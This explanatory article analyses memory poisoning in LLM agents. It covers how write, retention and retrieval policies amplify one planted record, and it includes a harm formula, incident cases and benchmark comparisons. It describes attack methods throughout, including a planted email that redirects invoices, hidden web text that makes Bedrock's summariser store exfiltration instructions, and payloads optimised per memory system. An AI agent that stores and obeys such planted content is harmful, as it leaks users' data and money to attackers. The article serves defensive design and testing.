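# How retention and retrieval policies in agent memory amplify poisoning, and how to design against it

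## How an agent's memory works and how a poisoned record causes harm

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it read email, browse the web, edit files or make payments. Many agents also save what they learn in a store outside the model and consult it in later tasks. In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker gets a false or hostile entry into that store, where it can influence the agent's work weeks later. The amount of work affected depends largely on ordinary design choices about what the agent saves, how long it keeps each entry, and which entries it retrieves for a given task.

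### Why agents keep a memory

An LLM on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its parameters, and within a session (one task or conversation, from start to finish) the model works only from its context, the text that the software gives it. The context has a limited length and is gone when the session ends, so users have to explain their preferences again in each new session. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes memory as what lets an otherwise static model adapt to its surroundings. GitHub ran an A/B test of memory in its coding assistant, Copilot. Developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed code changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none, according to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*.

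A longer context window does not replace agent memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that it improves recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over into later ones. Agent memory also differs from the document search that many chatbots use, in which the model looks things up in a collection that someone else maintains. Hu and colleagues concede that this boundary has blurred. The distinction still matters for security because an agent's memory comes from its own activity, much of which is reading text that strangers wrote.

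*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as an office assistant's note that the firm bills on the first of the month. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, such as sending a reminder that got a late customer to pay. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for closing the month's accounts. Dash and colleagues rate procedures as the most damaging target because the agent follows them directly rather than just taking them into account.

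All three kinds go through the same cycle of write, keep, retrieve and use. During or after a session, the agent picks out information that looks useful and saves it as a record. While keeping these records, many systems merge similar ones, summarise old ones or delete stale ones. When a later task begins, the software selects the records that seem relevant, or in some systems takes them all, and adds them to the context. The model uses them, together with the user's request, to decide what to do.

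Designers control this cycle through three policies. A *write policy* determines which content the system stores as records. A *retention policy* determines how the system condenses, ages, replaces or deletes records. A *retrieval policy* determines which records enter the context for a task.

### What a poisoned record is

A *poisoned record* is a stored memory whose content an attacker planted or shaped to change the agent's later behaviour. The running example comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). While sorting the inbox, an office assistant reads an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain outside address. An assistant without memory that acts on this email may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its context.

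The one-invoice version is an ordinary prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text planted in a page or message for an instruction. The effect of a prompt injection "typically disappears" when the conversation ends, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). The false preference may well enter memory through an injection, but what happens next differs in a few important ways.

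Dash and colleagues note that a prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, so the attacker has to get it there every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. A false claim also looks more trustworthy once it is stored. A claim from an outsider's email now sits among the assistant's notes about its own user, and current systems rarely keep reliable track of where a note came from. The attacker can phrase the claim as a plausible statement of fact or company policy rather than a command, which leaves little for a filter that searches for suspicious instructions to detect. Finally, Lin and colleagues observe that the poisoning is over before the damage starts, so a monitor that examines one session at a time never covers both.

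### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker assumed throughout controls a web page, email or document that the agent reads during its normal work, but has no access to the memory store. Dash and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), pose as the user, or watch the agent's reasoning. Yang and colleagues restrict the attacker further in their benchmark. The attacker appends text to one tool result, once, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks.

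Restricting access to the database does little against such an attacker, because the agent writes the record and has permission to do so. But if the system rewords, buries or deletes the record, the attacker gets no second try. Everything after the first read depends on how the system handles the record, which is why the three policies matter so much. Some published attacks assume more access. Lin and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require, which ranges from chatting with the agent as a user would to writing directly into the stored collection. They warn that success rates obtained under such different conditions are not directly comparable.

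### How many sessions one record affects

The harm from one poisoning attempt comes down to a short formula:

expected affected sessions = w × Σ (s × r × a) + D

"Expected" means the average over many such attempts, and Σ means summing the bracketed expression over all later sessions. The values of s, r and a may change from one session to the next.

| Factor | Meaning | What mainly sets it | Invoice example |
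|---|---|---|---|
| w | probability that the attempt leaves a poisoned record in the store | write policy | 0.5 |
| s | probability that the record, once written, still exists at that session | retention policy | 0.5 |
| r | probability that a surviving record enters the context | retrieval policy | 0.4 |
| a | probability that the agent acts on the record when it is in the context | the model, and any limits on what a memory may trigger | 0.5 |
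| D | further sessions affected only through records derived from the original | all of the above | 0 for now |

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the assistant sends ten invoices a week, each in its own session, and deletes every record after four weeks, so 40 later sessions take place before a record expires. It tidies its memory right after the email arrives, and the false preference has an even chance of surviving that and then staying until it expires. Each later session contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the 40 sessions add up to 4. Multiplying by the write probability of 0.5 gives an average of two misdirected invoices from one email.

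The average combines two different outcomes. Three in four attempts do nothing, because the assistant never writes the record or loses it in the tidy-up. Each of the remaining attempts affects eight invoices.

Doubling any one factor raises the expected number from 2 to 4. This happens if the assistant always stores the false preference (w = 1), if the record always survives, if the search finds it 80% of the time, or if the agent always obeys it. Doubling two factors raises the number to 8. Likewise, halving any factor halves the harm, and a defence that brings one factor close to zero makes the others almost irrelevant.

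This proportionality holds only while the other factors stay fixed, and in real systems they can change together. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of memory attacks, gives an example. Retrieving more records per task raises r by making a poisoned record more likely to enter the context, but it may also lower a by bringing in more clean records that support the right answer. Only an experiment can determine the net effect, and researchers have begun to measure the factors separately. MemoryDojo, for instance, logs whether the poison entered memory, whether it was retrieved, and whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted.

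The remaining term, D, accounts for *derived records*, which the agent writes or rewrites under the influence of an earlier record. For example, after sending an invoice to the false address, the assistant may save a note of the completed task that includes the address. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and track it separately from the persistence of the original record. Suppose that each poisoned record leads on average to half a new one with the same expected effects. The total is then multiplied by 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the expected number of affected sessions rises from 2 to 4. This is an upper estimate, because it counts a session twice if two poisoned records affect it. A derived record also has its own four-week retention period, so the false address can remain in memory after the record that introduced it expires.

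### How a designer amplifies poisoning without meaning to

*Amplification* is the increase in the number of later sessions that one poisoned record affects under one policy compared with another, all else equal, expressed here as a ratio. If the office assistant loads all of its memory into every session instead of searching it, r rises from 0.4 to 1 and the expected number of affected sessions rises from 2 to 5, an amplification of 2.5. If its owner keeps the search but holds records for a year, there are 520 later sessions instead of 40, and the expected number affected is 26. With both changes, the expected number is 65.

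The Hermes agent, developed by Nous Research, loads all of its memory entries into the system prompt at the start of each session and leaves that text unchanged until the session ends. Keeping the text unchanged makes the system faster because it can reuse computation it has already done. A poisoned entry is loaded along with the rest, so it is present in every session.

Retention rules can also help a poisoned record survive. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview of Copilot's memory, it said that memories expire after 28 days to keep out stale information. In its engineering account, GitHub (2026) adds that when a memory proves useful and its citations check out, the system encourages the agent to store it again, which renews its date. That is sensible for facts about code, which the agent can check against the code itself. But an assistant has no such check for a preference about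 invoices, and a false one that it uses ten times a week would look very useful. Lin and colleagues make the general point that retention rules based on frequent or recent use may inadvertently keep hostile entries and discard legitimate ones.

*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the software-security organisation OWASP, argues that carrying context forward makes agents both useful and vulnerable. Dash and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments in which Hermes, an agent that writes and loads memory more freely than OpenClaw, was considerably easier to poison. The two agents differ in several respects, so the comparison cannot show how much each design choice contributed, but the direction of the result is what the formula would predict.

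### Two documented cases

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant records in the memory of people's AI assistants as marketing. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. The companies usually put the prompt in a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. All the companies were real businesses, and freely available tools made the buttons easy to add.

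Microsoft counted only attempts, so its count doesn't show how often they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. These companies also had an advantage over the attacker assumed here, because their request arrived through the user's own input box after a click. The records they wanted could have a broad effect. One that describes a financial website as trustworthy could affect the answer to any question about money, whereas a false invoice address matters only when the assistant sends an invoice. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments that strangers post there.

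The other case is a demonstration that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published in October 2025 as *When AI Remembers Too Much*. Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents, and switched on its memory feature. At the end of each session, Bedrock has an LLM summarise the conversation, then stores the summary and adds it to the instructions for every later session with that user. Lu and Chen had a user ask the assistant to read a web page containing hidden text. The text targeted the summarising step, so nothing odd happened during the session, but the summary included the attacker's instructions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly and silently sent the details to the attacker's server.

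Bedrock loaded memories automatically, so r in the formula was 1, and developers can keep memories for up to 365 days. Each user had a separate memory, so the damage was limited to one victim. Lu and Chen used Amazon's default templates but left its optional guardrails off, and they attribute the result to prompt injection, an unsolved problem, rather than to a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon's representatives replied that the risk is easy to mitigate with the platform's existing features, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in check on incoming requests and guardrail against prompt attacks can stop this particular attack.

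## Measuring how far one poisoned record reaches

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, provides values for the formula's factors in five memory systems under the same attack. Microsoft's count of attempts and Unit 42's demonstration don't provide these values.

### What the benchmark does

The benchmark contains 155 trajectories. In each, an agent works through a series of ordinary tasks, starting each one with a fresh context but keeping its memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an established test of prompt injection, and cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to a single domain. Another 31 mix the domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences after the researchers have filled the memory with an average of 48 sessions of harmless recorded conversations.

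The attacker makes a single insertion, normally in the first task session, requesting an action that the researchers can check afterwards, such as transferring $10 to a certain account in the banking tasks or recommending a certain hotel in the travel tasks. Before each later session, the memory system retrieves records for the new task, and when the session ends, it processes a transcript in its usual way. The transcript leaves out the retrieved memories so that the store doesn't fill up with copies of its own records. A poisoned record can therefore spread only through what the agent writes or does, and a system that saves its whole context would probably spread it faster.

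The benchmark has its own abbreviations for its measurements, which correspond to plainer terms as follows.

| Term used here | MemoryDojo's name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate | ISR | share of runs in which the store contains the poison after the insertion session |
| Retrieval rate | RSR | share of all later sessions in which the poison enters the context |
| Uptake rate | BRT given retrieval | share of the sessions with poison in context in which the agent does what the attacker wants |
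| Reach | BRT | share of all later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wants |
| Runs affected | BR | share of runs with at least one such session |

An LLM judge decides whether a record or context contains the poison, and it counts exact copies, rewordings and fragments alike. A write rate near 100% can therefore include records that lost part of the instruction. The retrieval rate is calculated over all later sessions, including those in runs where the system never stored the poison. It therefore corresponds to w × s × r in the formula, with derived records included, and not to r alone.

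### How the five systems store and return records

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) models agent memory on a card index of linked notes. In MemoryDojo, each session becomes one note, which keeps the original text and adds keywords, tags and a short description from an LLM. The system links the new note to related ones and may rewrite older notes' descriptions in light of it. To search, the system compares the query's embedding with each note's. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then uses *top-k retrieval*, returning the k notes with the highest similarity scores, however low those scores are. Yang and colleagues set k to 5, counting linked neighbours. Five notes can still contain a lot of text, because each can hold most of a session, including any text that a stranger put there.

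*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphiti, the engine of a commercial memory service. Graphiti too keeps the full text of each session, which it calls an "episode". It extracts entities, such as people and companies, and the facts that connect them from these episodes. A search returns facts and short summaries, but not the episodes. Graphiti returned ten facts per task in MemoryDojo.

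Letta divides memory into tiers. Older messages and a long-term archive stay outside the context until the agent searches them, according to Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*. Core memory consists of short blocks of text, which Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes as always visible. The agent can edit these blocks unless the developer makes them read-only. Core memory is *always-loaded memory*, meaning it enters the context of every session without a search. MemoryDojo supplied the core blocks plus up to five results from each of the two searches.

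Mem0 stores short facts instead of whole sessions. The original version, presented in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), used an LLM to extract facts from a conversation. It compared each one with similar stored facts, then added, updated or deleted a fact, or did nothing. Mem0 has since dropped the comparison and now only adds facts, so a new fact is stored alongside the old one it contradicts, and the search has to rank the right one higher. MemoryDojo tested this kind of add-only writing, retrieving up to 20 results per task and excluding those with very low scores.

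*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate retrieval. It gives each memory a heading and several "cue anchors", short phrases that act as extra index entries, and connects it to an account of the episode it came from. A search starts with the best matches and can then rephrase the query, follow links to further memories, or stop. It returns the source episodes along with the facts.

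### Where the gap between systems arises

The table gives results for single-domain trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna acted as the agent and also did the memory systems' internal processing. The payload (the attacker's text) was plain and not tuned to any particular system.

| System | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Uptake rate | Reach | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
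| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The poison can influence a later session only if it enters that session's context, so reach equals the retrieval rate times the uptake rate. This gives 89.84% × 23.39% = 21.0% for A-MEM and 33.43% × 23.21% = 7.8% for Graphiti. The 93 runs contain 709 later sessions. A-MEM put poison into the context of about 637 of these, and the agent acted on it in 149. With Graphiti, the counts were about 237 and 55.

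A-MEM and Graphiti stored the poison almost equally often, and the agent obeyed it almost equally often once it was in context. A-MEM retrieved the poison 2.7 times as often as Graphiti, and its reach was also 2.7 times as great, so retrieval accounts for nearly the whole gap in reach. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti's episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the facts its search returned did not mention it.

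Mem0 had a similar reach for a different reason. It stored the poison in only 61% of runs, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be because fact extraction discards some of what it reads. Its retrieval rate of 57% includes the runs that stored no poison. Dividing 56.7 by 60.8 to allow for this gives about 93%, so a poisoned record, once stored, came back in nearly every later session. The division is approximate because the runs differ in length. On that basis, Mem0 retrieves poison more reliably than any of the other four. Dash and colleagues also evaluate writing and retrieval as separate steps, so comparing their retrieval rates with MemoryDojo's requires checking whether both include attempts that never produced a record.

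Reach also doesn't show how the damage is spread across runs. Letta's reach was 15%, but the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in only 17% of its runs. An affected Letta run therefore had about seven affected sessions, while the average run had fewer than eight later sessions. Affected A-MEM runs had about three and a half affected sessions each, but there were many more of these runs. If the office assistant followed Letta's pattern, most planted emails would have no effect, and a few would redirect almost every later invoice.

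### Stronger payloads and fuller stores

With the plain payload, four of the five systems had an uptake rate between 23% and 24%. Yang and colleagues then had an LLM revise the payload for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. The optimised payloads raised uptake on every system. Uptake doubled to 47% on A-MEM and rose from 24% to 64% on Letta, where retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%. This gave Letta the highest reach, 46%, even though A-MEM and Memora retrieved poison in 93% of later sessions. An uptake rate measured with one payload evidently doesn't carry over to another, though a retrieval rate can do so reasonably well.

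Optimising the payloads sometimes made them less effective in the session where they were inserted but more effective in later ones. On Mem0, the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker in the insertion session fell from 21% to 10%, while reach in later sessions rose from 8% to 21%. On Graphiti, immediate success fell from 23% to 4%, and later reach rose slightly. Testing these systems one session at a time would have made the attack look weaker.

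The next table gives reach under five conditions.

| System | One domain, plain payload | One domain, optimised payload | Optimised payload inserted halfway | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
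| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Mixing domains lowers reach mainly because the agent has fewer chances to act on the poison. A poisoned note about bank transfers, for example, has little effect while the agent is comparing rental cars. With A-MEM, the poison was in context in 66% of the sessions outside its own domain, but the agent acted on it in only 5% of those, compared with 27% inside the domain.

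The long history affects a different stage, retrieval. For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by 30 points or more compared with the same tasks and an initially empty memory, while uptake hardly changed. This is *dilution*, the fall in a record's chance of being retrieved as other records compete with it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), among other studies, also found that an attack was weaker when the memory started with relevant, correct records.

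Letta had looked the most dangerous system with an empty memory, but it looked the safest when its memory already held benign records, as its reach fell from 14% to zero. It still stored the poison in 96% of runs, but its retrieval rate dropped from 56% to 8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the benign memory, which may influence what Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises it. That would fit Letta's all-or-nothing pattern, because a record in core memory is present every time, while one left in the archive has to rank high enough in a search.

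The attack may still sometimes work. Zero successes in these 124 runs (31 trajectories with four attack objectives each) would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.4% if the runs were independent. They share task sequences, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also tuned their payloads on memories that started out empty, and an attacker who expected a full memory might do better.

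Memora's reach after the long history was only 5.3%, but the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 45.16% of runs (56 out of 124). An affected run had two or three affected sessions. Which percentage matters more depends on the harm. Reach is the better guide for misdirected invoices, because each one costs roughly the same. If the attacker wants a password, the share of runs affected matters more, because one session is enough to get it.

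Reach also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues repeated the single-domain test with three other models, using the payloads they had optimised against GPT-5.6-Luna. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta placed poison in the agent's context in every later session, but its reach was only 15%. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved poison in 38% of sessions and the agent acted on it in 0.28%. The order of the other systems changed between models, but Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four, so its result is the most robust of the comparisons.

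### Copies and links

MemoryDojo also records whether the poison entered the context through the original record (persistence), a derived record (propagation) or both. With the plain payload, 60% of A-MEM's poisoned sessions contained only the original, 8% only derived records, and 32% both. With the optimised payload, the split was 37%, 13% and 50%. A derived record was thus present in 63% of the sessions poisoned by the optimised payload, and would have remained there if only the original had been deleted. The share of poisoned sessions with a derived record was 54% for Letta, 52% for Memora, 46% for Mem0 and 37% for Graphiti.

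Several records that agree may also be more persuasive than one. If the office assistant finds the false invoice preference together with three notes about invoices it has already sent to that address, the preference looks like standing practice. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of reinforcement helps explain the higher uptake, but their figures can't show whether the extra copies cause it. An agent that obeys more often also writes more notes about having obeyed, so uptake and propagation would rise together even if the extra copies had no persuasive effect. How far such copying can go over a long series of tasks depends on whether the agent uses its own past answers as examples.

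A poisoned record can also enter the context without matching the task, because retrieving a harmless fact can bring in the rest of its session. In one Memora run, the search returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned. The system then fetched the seven episodes those facts came from, and one contained the attacker's text.

In the invoice example, the assistant might have read the false preference while sorting an inbox that also contained a supplier's new phone number. When the user asks for the number weeks later, the search finds it and the link brings in the whole episode, including the false preference, even though nobody mentioned invoices. The more useful facts a session produced, the more ways there are to retrieve its episode. If it produced ten, and each has an independent 5% chance of coming up in a given task, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

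Designers add such links for good reasons. Xia and colleagues point out that isolated facts lose the context an agent needs to reason with them, and they report state-of-the-art scores on two tests of long-term recall. But a filter has to examine the final context, after the system has followed every link, because checking only the search results would miss what the links add.

### Why comparing whole systems cannot isolate one policy

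MemoryDojo makes it plausible that a designer should return extracted facts instead of full episodes, but does not establish it. A-MEM and Graphiti differ in what they return, how many items they return, whether linked neighbours count, and how they rank the candidates. The multiplication shows that the gap arises at the retrieval stage, but not which of these differences produced it, and Yang and colleagues describe their experiment as a comparison of complete memory integrations. For the same reason, the ratio of 2.7 is not an amplification figure, which would require everything else to be equal.

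A cleaner experiment would be to run Graphiti twice, once returning only facts and once returning the same facts with their source episodes. This should be feasible because Rasmussen and colleagues built the graph so that software can trace each fact to its episode. If the second version had a reach near 20%, the episodes would be the cause.

Research on the usefulness of memory has already run into this problem. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared Mem0 with a plain search over the unedited conversation on 88 questions, and Mem0 scored 72.7% to the search's 61.4%. When Wang changed only the embedding model in the plain search, its score rose to 73.9%, slightly ahead of Mem0. Mem0's apparent advantage had come from the weaker embedding model in the original search. The answering model made an equally large difference. Claude Sonnet scored 31 points higher with the plain search than with the entire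 history in its context, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher with the entire history.

Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, held more constant by giving three memory systems the same tasks, prompts and limit of three records per search. Even so, Acontext retrieved the most records and its answers overlapped with them the least, while Mem0 retrieved fewer and its answers drew on them more. They attribute their results to whole configurations of memory and model, not to single mechanisms. Neither study involved an attacker, but the same confusion could arise with poisoned records.

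### A test for one's own system

A team that runs its own agent can change one setting and leave the rest alone, unlike a benchmark that compares products. The procedure below takes its main elements from MemoryDojo and the more tightly controlled studies of memory.

1. Fix the poisoned record. Work in a sandbox with dummy accounts, and choose a harmless action that the logs can confirm, such as sending an invoice to a test address. Put the text in the same tool result every time. Since wording alone took Letta's uptake from 24% to 64%, it is worth repeating the whole test with several wordings, each of them unchanged across the policies under comparison.

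2. Fix the models and vary one policy. "Models" here includes the one that writes memories and the one that produces embeddings, because either could reverse the result. Then change a single thing: the number of records per search, say, or the expiry date, or whether linked episodes come along. If the model may change in production, repeat the comparison with each candidate. *MemCut* (2026), which examines how completely agents forget deleted facts, does this with five memory designs and four models. It also helps to include a condition in which the policy should make no difference. *MemForm* (2026) has an attack that depends on the order in which a system merges its experiences, and as a control it includes a memory that does no merging. In all 209 cases, reversing the order left the retrieved records and the predictions exactly the same.

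3. Fill the store with realistic history. An empty memory would have put Letta at the wrong end of the ranking. The history should include records that compete with the poisoned one, which for the office assistant means genuine invoices and genuine billing preferences, and not just unrelated chat. Save a snapshot and start every run from a fresh copy of it. If the policy under test governs writing or retention, replay the history separately under each version, because the two stores would have come to differ long before the attack.

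4. Follow many sessions, in which some tasks are close to the attacker's aim and others are far from it. The test should last at least one full retention period on a simulated clock, so that every scheduled summary, merge and deletion has a chance to run. For the assistant with ten invoices a week and a four-week expiry, that means 40 invoice sessions plus its other work. Some runs should insert the poison midway instead of at the start.

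5. Repeat with independent random seeds, or with fresh runs where the model provider offers no seeds. Both the agent and the LLM judge vary from one run to the next. Chhikara and colleagues ran each method ten times for this reason and published the spread as well as the mean. The unit to count is the run and not the session, because all the sessions in a run depend on whether one record got in. Telling a policy that affects 45% of runs from one that affects 25% takes about 85 runs of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same task sequences for both policies and comparing them pair by pair, as Wang does with questions, usually reduces that number. Some runs should contain no poison at all, since an agent may recommend the attacker's hotel simply because it is a good hotel.

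6. Report every stage, with its denominator: write rate, retrieval rate, uptake rate, reach and runs affected. Give direct retrieval, retrieval through links and derived records separately. Report how well the agent does its job too, because a memory that never returns anything has a reach of zero. After the long history, agents with Graphiti correctly answered 70% of questions about earlier conversations and agents with A-MEM 77%, so Graphiti's low reach did not come from a search that finds nothing.

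An overall success rate can be badly misleading, and so can the rates for one or two stages alone. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), for tasks close to the attacker's aim, agents retrieved the poisoned record 94% to 98% of the time and then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Yet overall success ranged from 3% to 66%, so with some models most attacks must have failed earlier, presumably at the writing stage. An overall rate can hide changes in individual stages. Suppose that returning more records raises the office assistant's retrieval rate from 40% to 60%, but the additional clean records lower its uptake rate from 50% to 33%. Reach stays at 20%, so the change looks harmless, but a payload that restored the old uptake rate would raise reach to 30%.

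## Deciding what may be written to memory

If the system never stores a poisoned record, no later session can retrieve it, act on it or copy it. Four of the five systems in MemoryDojo stored the poison in nearly every run, but other experiments have found write rates from 6% to 100%, depending on the agent's rules and the model that applies them.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what determines its content.

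| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | text that tells the agent to remember something | the text itself |
| Standing policy | any content the agent meets during a task | the model's reading of a rule in the system prompt |
| Compaction | a full context or the end of a session | the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | a new kind of task, a recovered error or a correction | the model's judgement that the steps are reusable |

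The first channel lets users tell the assistant to remember something, such as their preference for PDFs. But a sentence in an email can trigger the same kind of write through prompt injection. The other three channels need no command. The model selects what to store, so an attacker only has to supply content that meets its selection criteria.

Another problem with compaction is that the usual summarising prompts don't instruct the model to separate the user's statements from web page content. Hermes saves finished procedure files without any inspection.

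### Why "save what is important" admits false facts

The system prompt for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, includes an instruction to save relevant or important information, and Dash and colleagues note that such vague rules are common. Suppose the office assistant has the same rule and reads the email about the outside invoice address. The claim counts as important because it concerns a task the assistant performs ten times a week and will matter for months. The rule doesn't require the assistant to check whether the claim is true or who is entitled to make it. A genuine change of address would read the same, so a model that follows the rule correctly will save either one.

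How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) simulated a back-office assistant that reads documents about companies' payout accounts and contacts, and asked six current models what, if anything, to remember. Llama 4 Maverick saved every planted item, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of them. Undefended agents that saved a planted item usually went on to take a wrong action. With a rule this open, switching models can change the write rate more than tenfold even if the memory settings stay the same.

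The more cautious models seem to have reacted more to tone than to substance. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded planted documents (34 of 290) and 53% of the plainly worded ones (132 of 250). Some were also cautious about honest documents. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payout accounts it read, but it saved 37 of the 50 plainly worded planted items. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the planted items also covered topics Luna was more willing to save, such as billing contacts, but Luna still couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

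### Comparing two agents' write rules

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 cases in six attack classes. In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task that involves reading the attacker's text. An LLM judge then searches the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If the judge finds either, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response follows the stored instruction.

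This second figure, which the benchmark calls a retrieval rate, measures behaviour only in cases where the write succeeded. It combines the formula's terms for survival, retrieval and uptake (s × r × a) for one session, so it is not comparable with MemoryDojo's retrieval rate.

In the table, "acted on" is this second figure. The "whole chain" columns show the product of the two rates for each class, which Dash and colleagues did not calculate.

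| Attack class | Hermes: written | Hermes: acted on | Hermes: whole chain | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on | OpenClaw: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% |
| Repeated claim that ends up in a summary | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% |
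| Plausible false fact | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% |
| Invented record of a past success | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Average | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% |

An attempt changed later behaviour about 43% of the time on Hermes and 5% of the time on OpenClaw. The two systems differed most in how often they stored plausible false facts, the class that includes the invoice email. Hermes stored 64.50% of these and OpenClaw 8.33%, and the whole chain succeeded on OpenClaw in about three of 600 cases. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in storage to Hermes's more permissive rule and its low, 2,200-character threshold for condensing memory.

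Most of the overall gap, however, arises after the write. Over the five classes that apply to both agents, Hermes stored the poison twice as often as OpenClaw and was nearly four times as likely to act on it once stored. The second ratio is weak evidence about write rules, because Hermes loads its memory automatically while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. The first reflects differences in the agents' prompts and compaction as well as in their write rules.

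Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but Motwani's results suggest that another model could give very different rates. In the email, Slack and web cases, MPBench also put the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. An agent in real use may not get that warning.

A low write rate offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each email had an independent 8.33% chance of leaving a false fact in memory, the chance that at least one of 20 emails would succeed is 1 − 0.9167²⁰, or about 82%. Real attempts on the same agent wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be far above 8%.

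### Changing only how much the agent saves

Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, varied how much an agent stores while keeping the model, the questions and the rest of the memory process the same, a control that comparing two finished products can't provide. They split each session into small units, had the agent's own LLM rank the units by likely future usefulness, and stored only the top-ranked share, which ranged from nothing to everything. The experiment covered 11 models, two sets of questions about long conversations, and two kinds of attack.

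When the agents stored less than 30% of the units, attacks almost never worked, but the agents answered at most about 15% to 20% of questions correctly even without an attacker. When they stored 30% to 50%, they answered 20% to 42% correctly, and attack success generally stayed below 10%. When they stored everything, attacks succeeded 37% to 64% of the time, while accuracy without an attacker had levelled off. Storing the lowest-ranked units therefore added a lot of risk but improved accuracy little.

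How content is ranked for storage matters, as well as how much is stored. In a follow-up with one model, storing the half that an LLM ranked highest gave 43% to 47% correct answers and 2% to 8% attack success. Storing the first half in chronological order gave 33% correct answers and 27% attack success.

This result may not carry over to the invoice email. Zang and colleagues ranked the helpful and hostile sessions separately, so storing half of the units also meant storing half of the attacker's text. That could break up an attack that needs several pieces, but a false preference that fits in one sentence might rank first and enter memory at almost any setting. The result is therefore better evidence against saving whole sessions than for storing any particular percentage.

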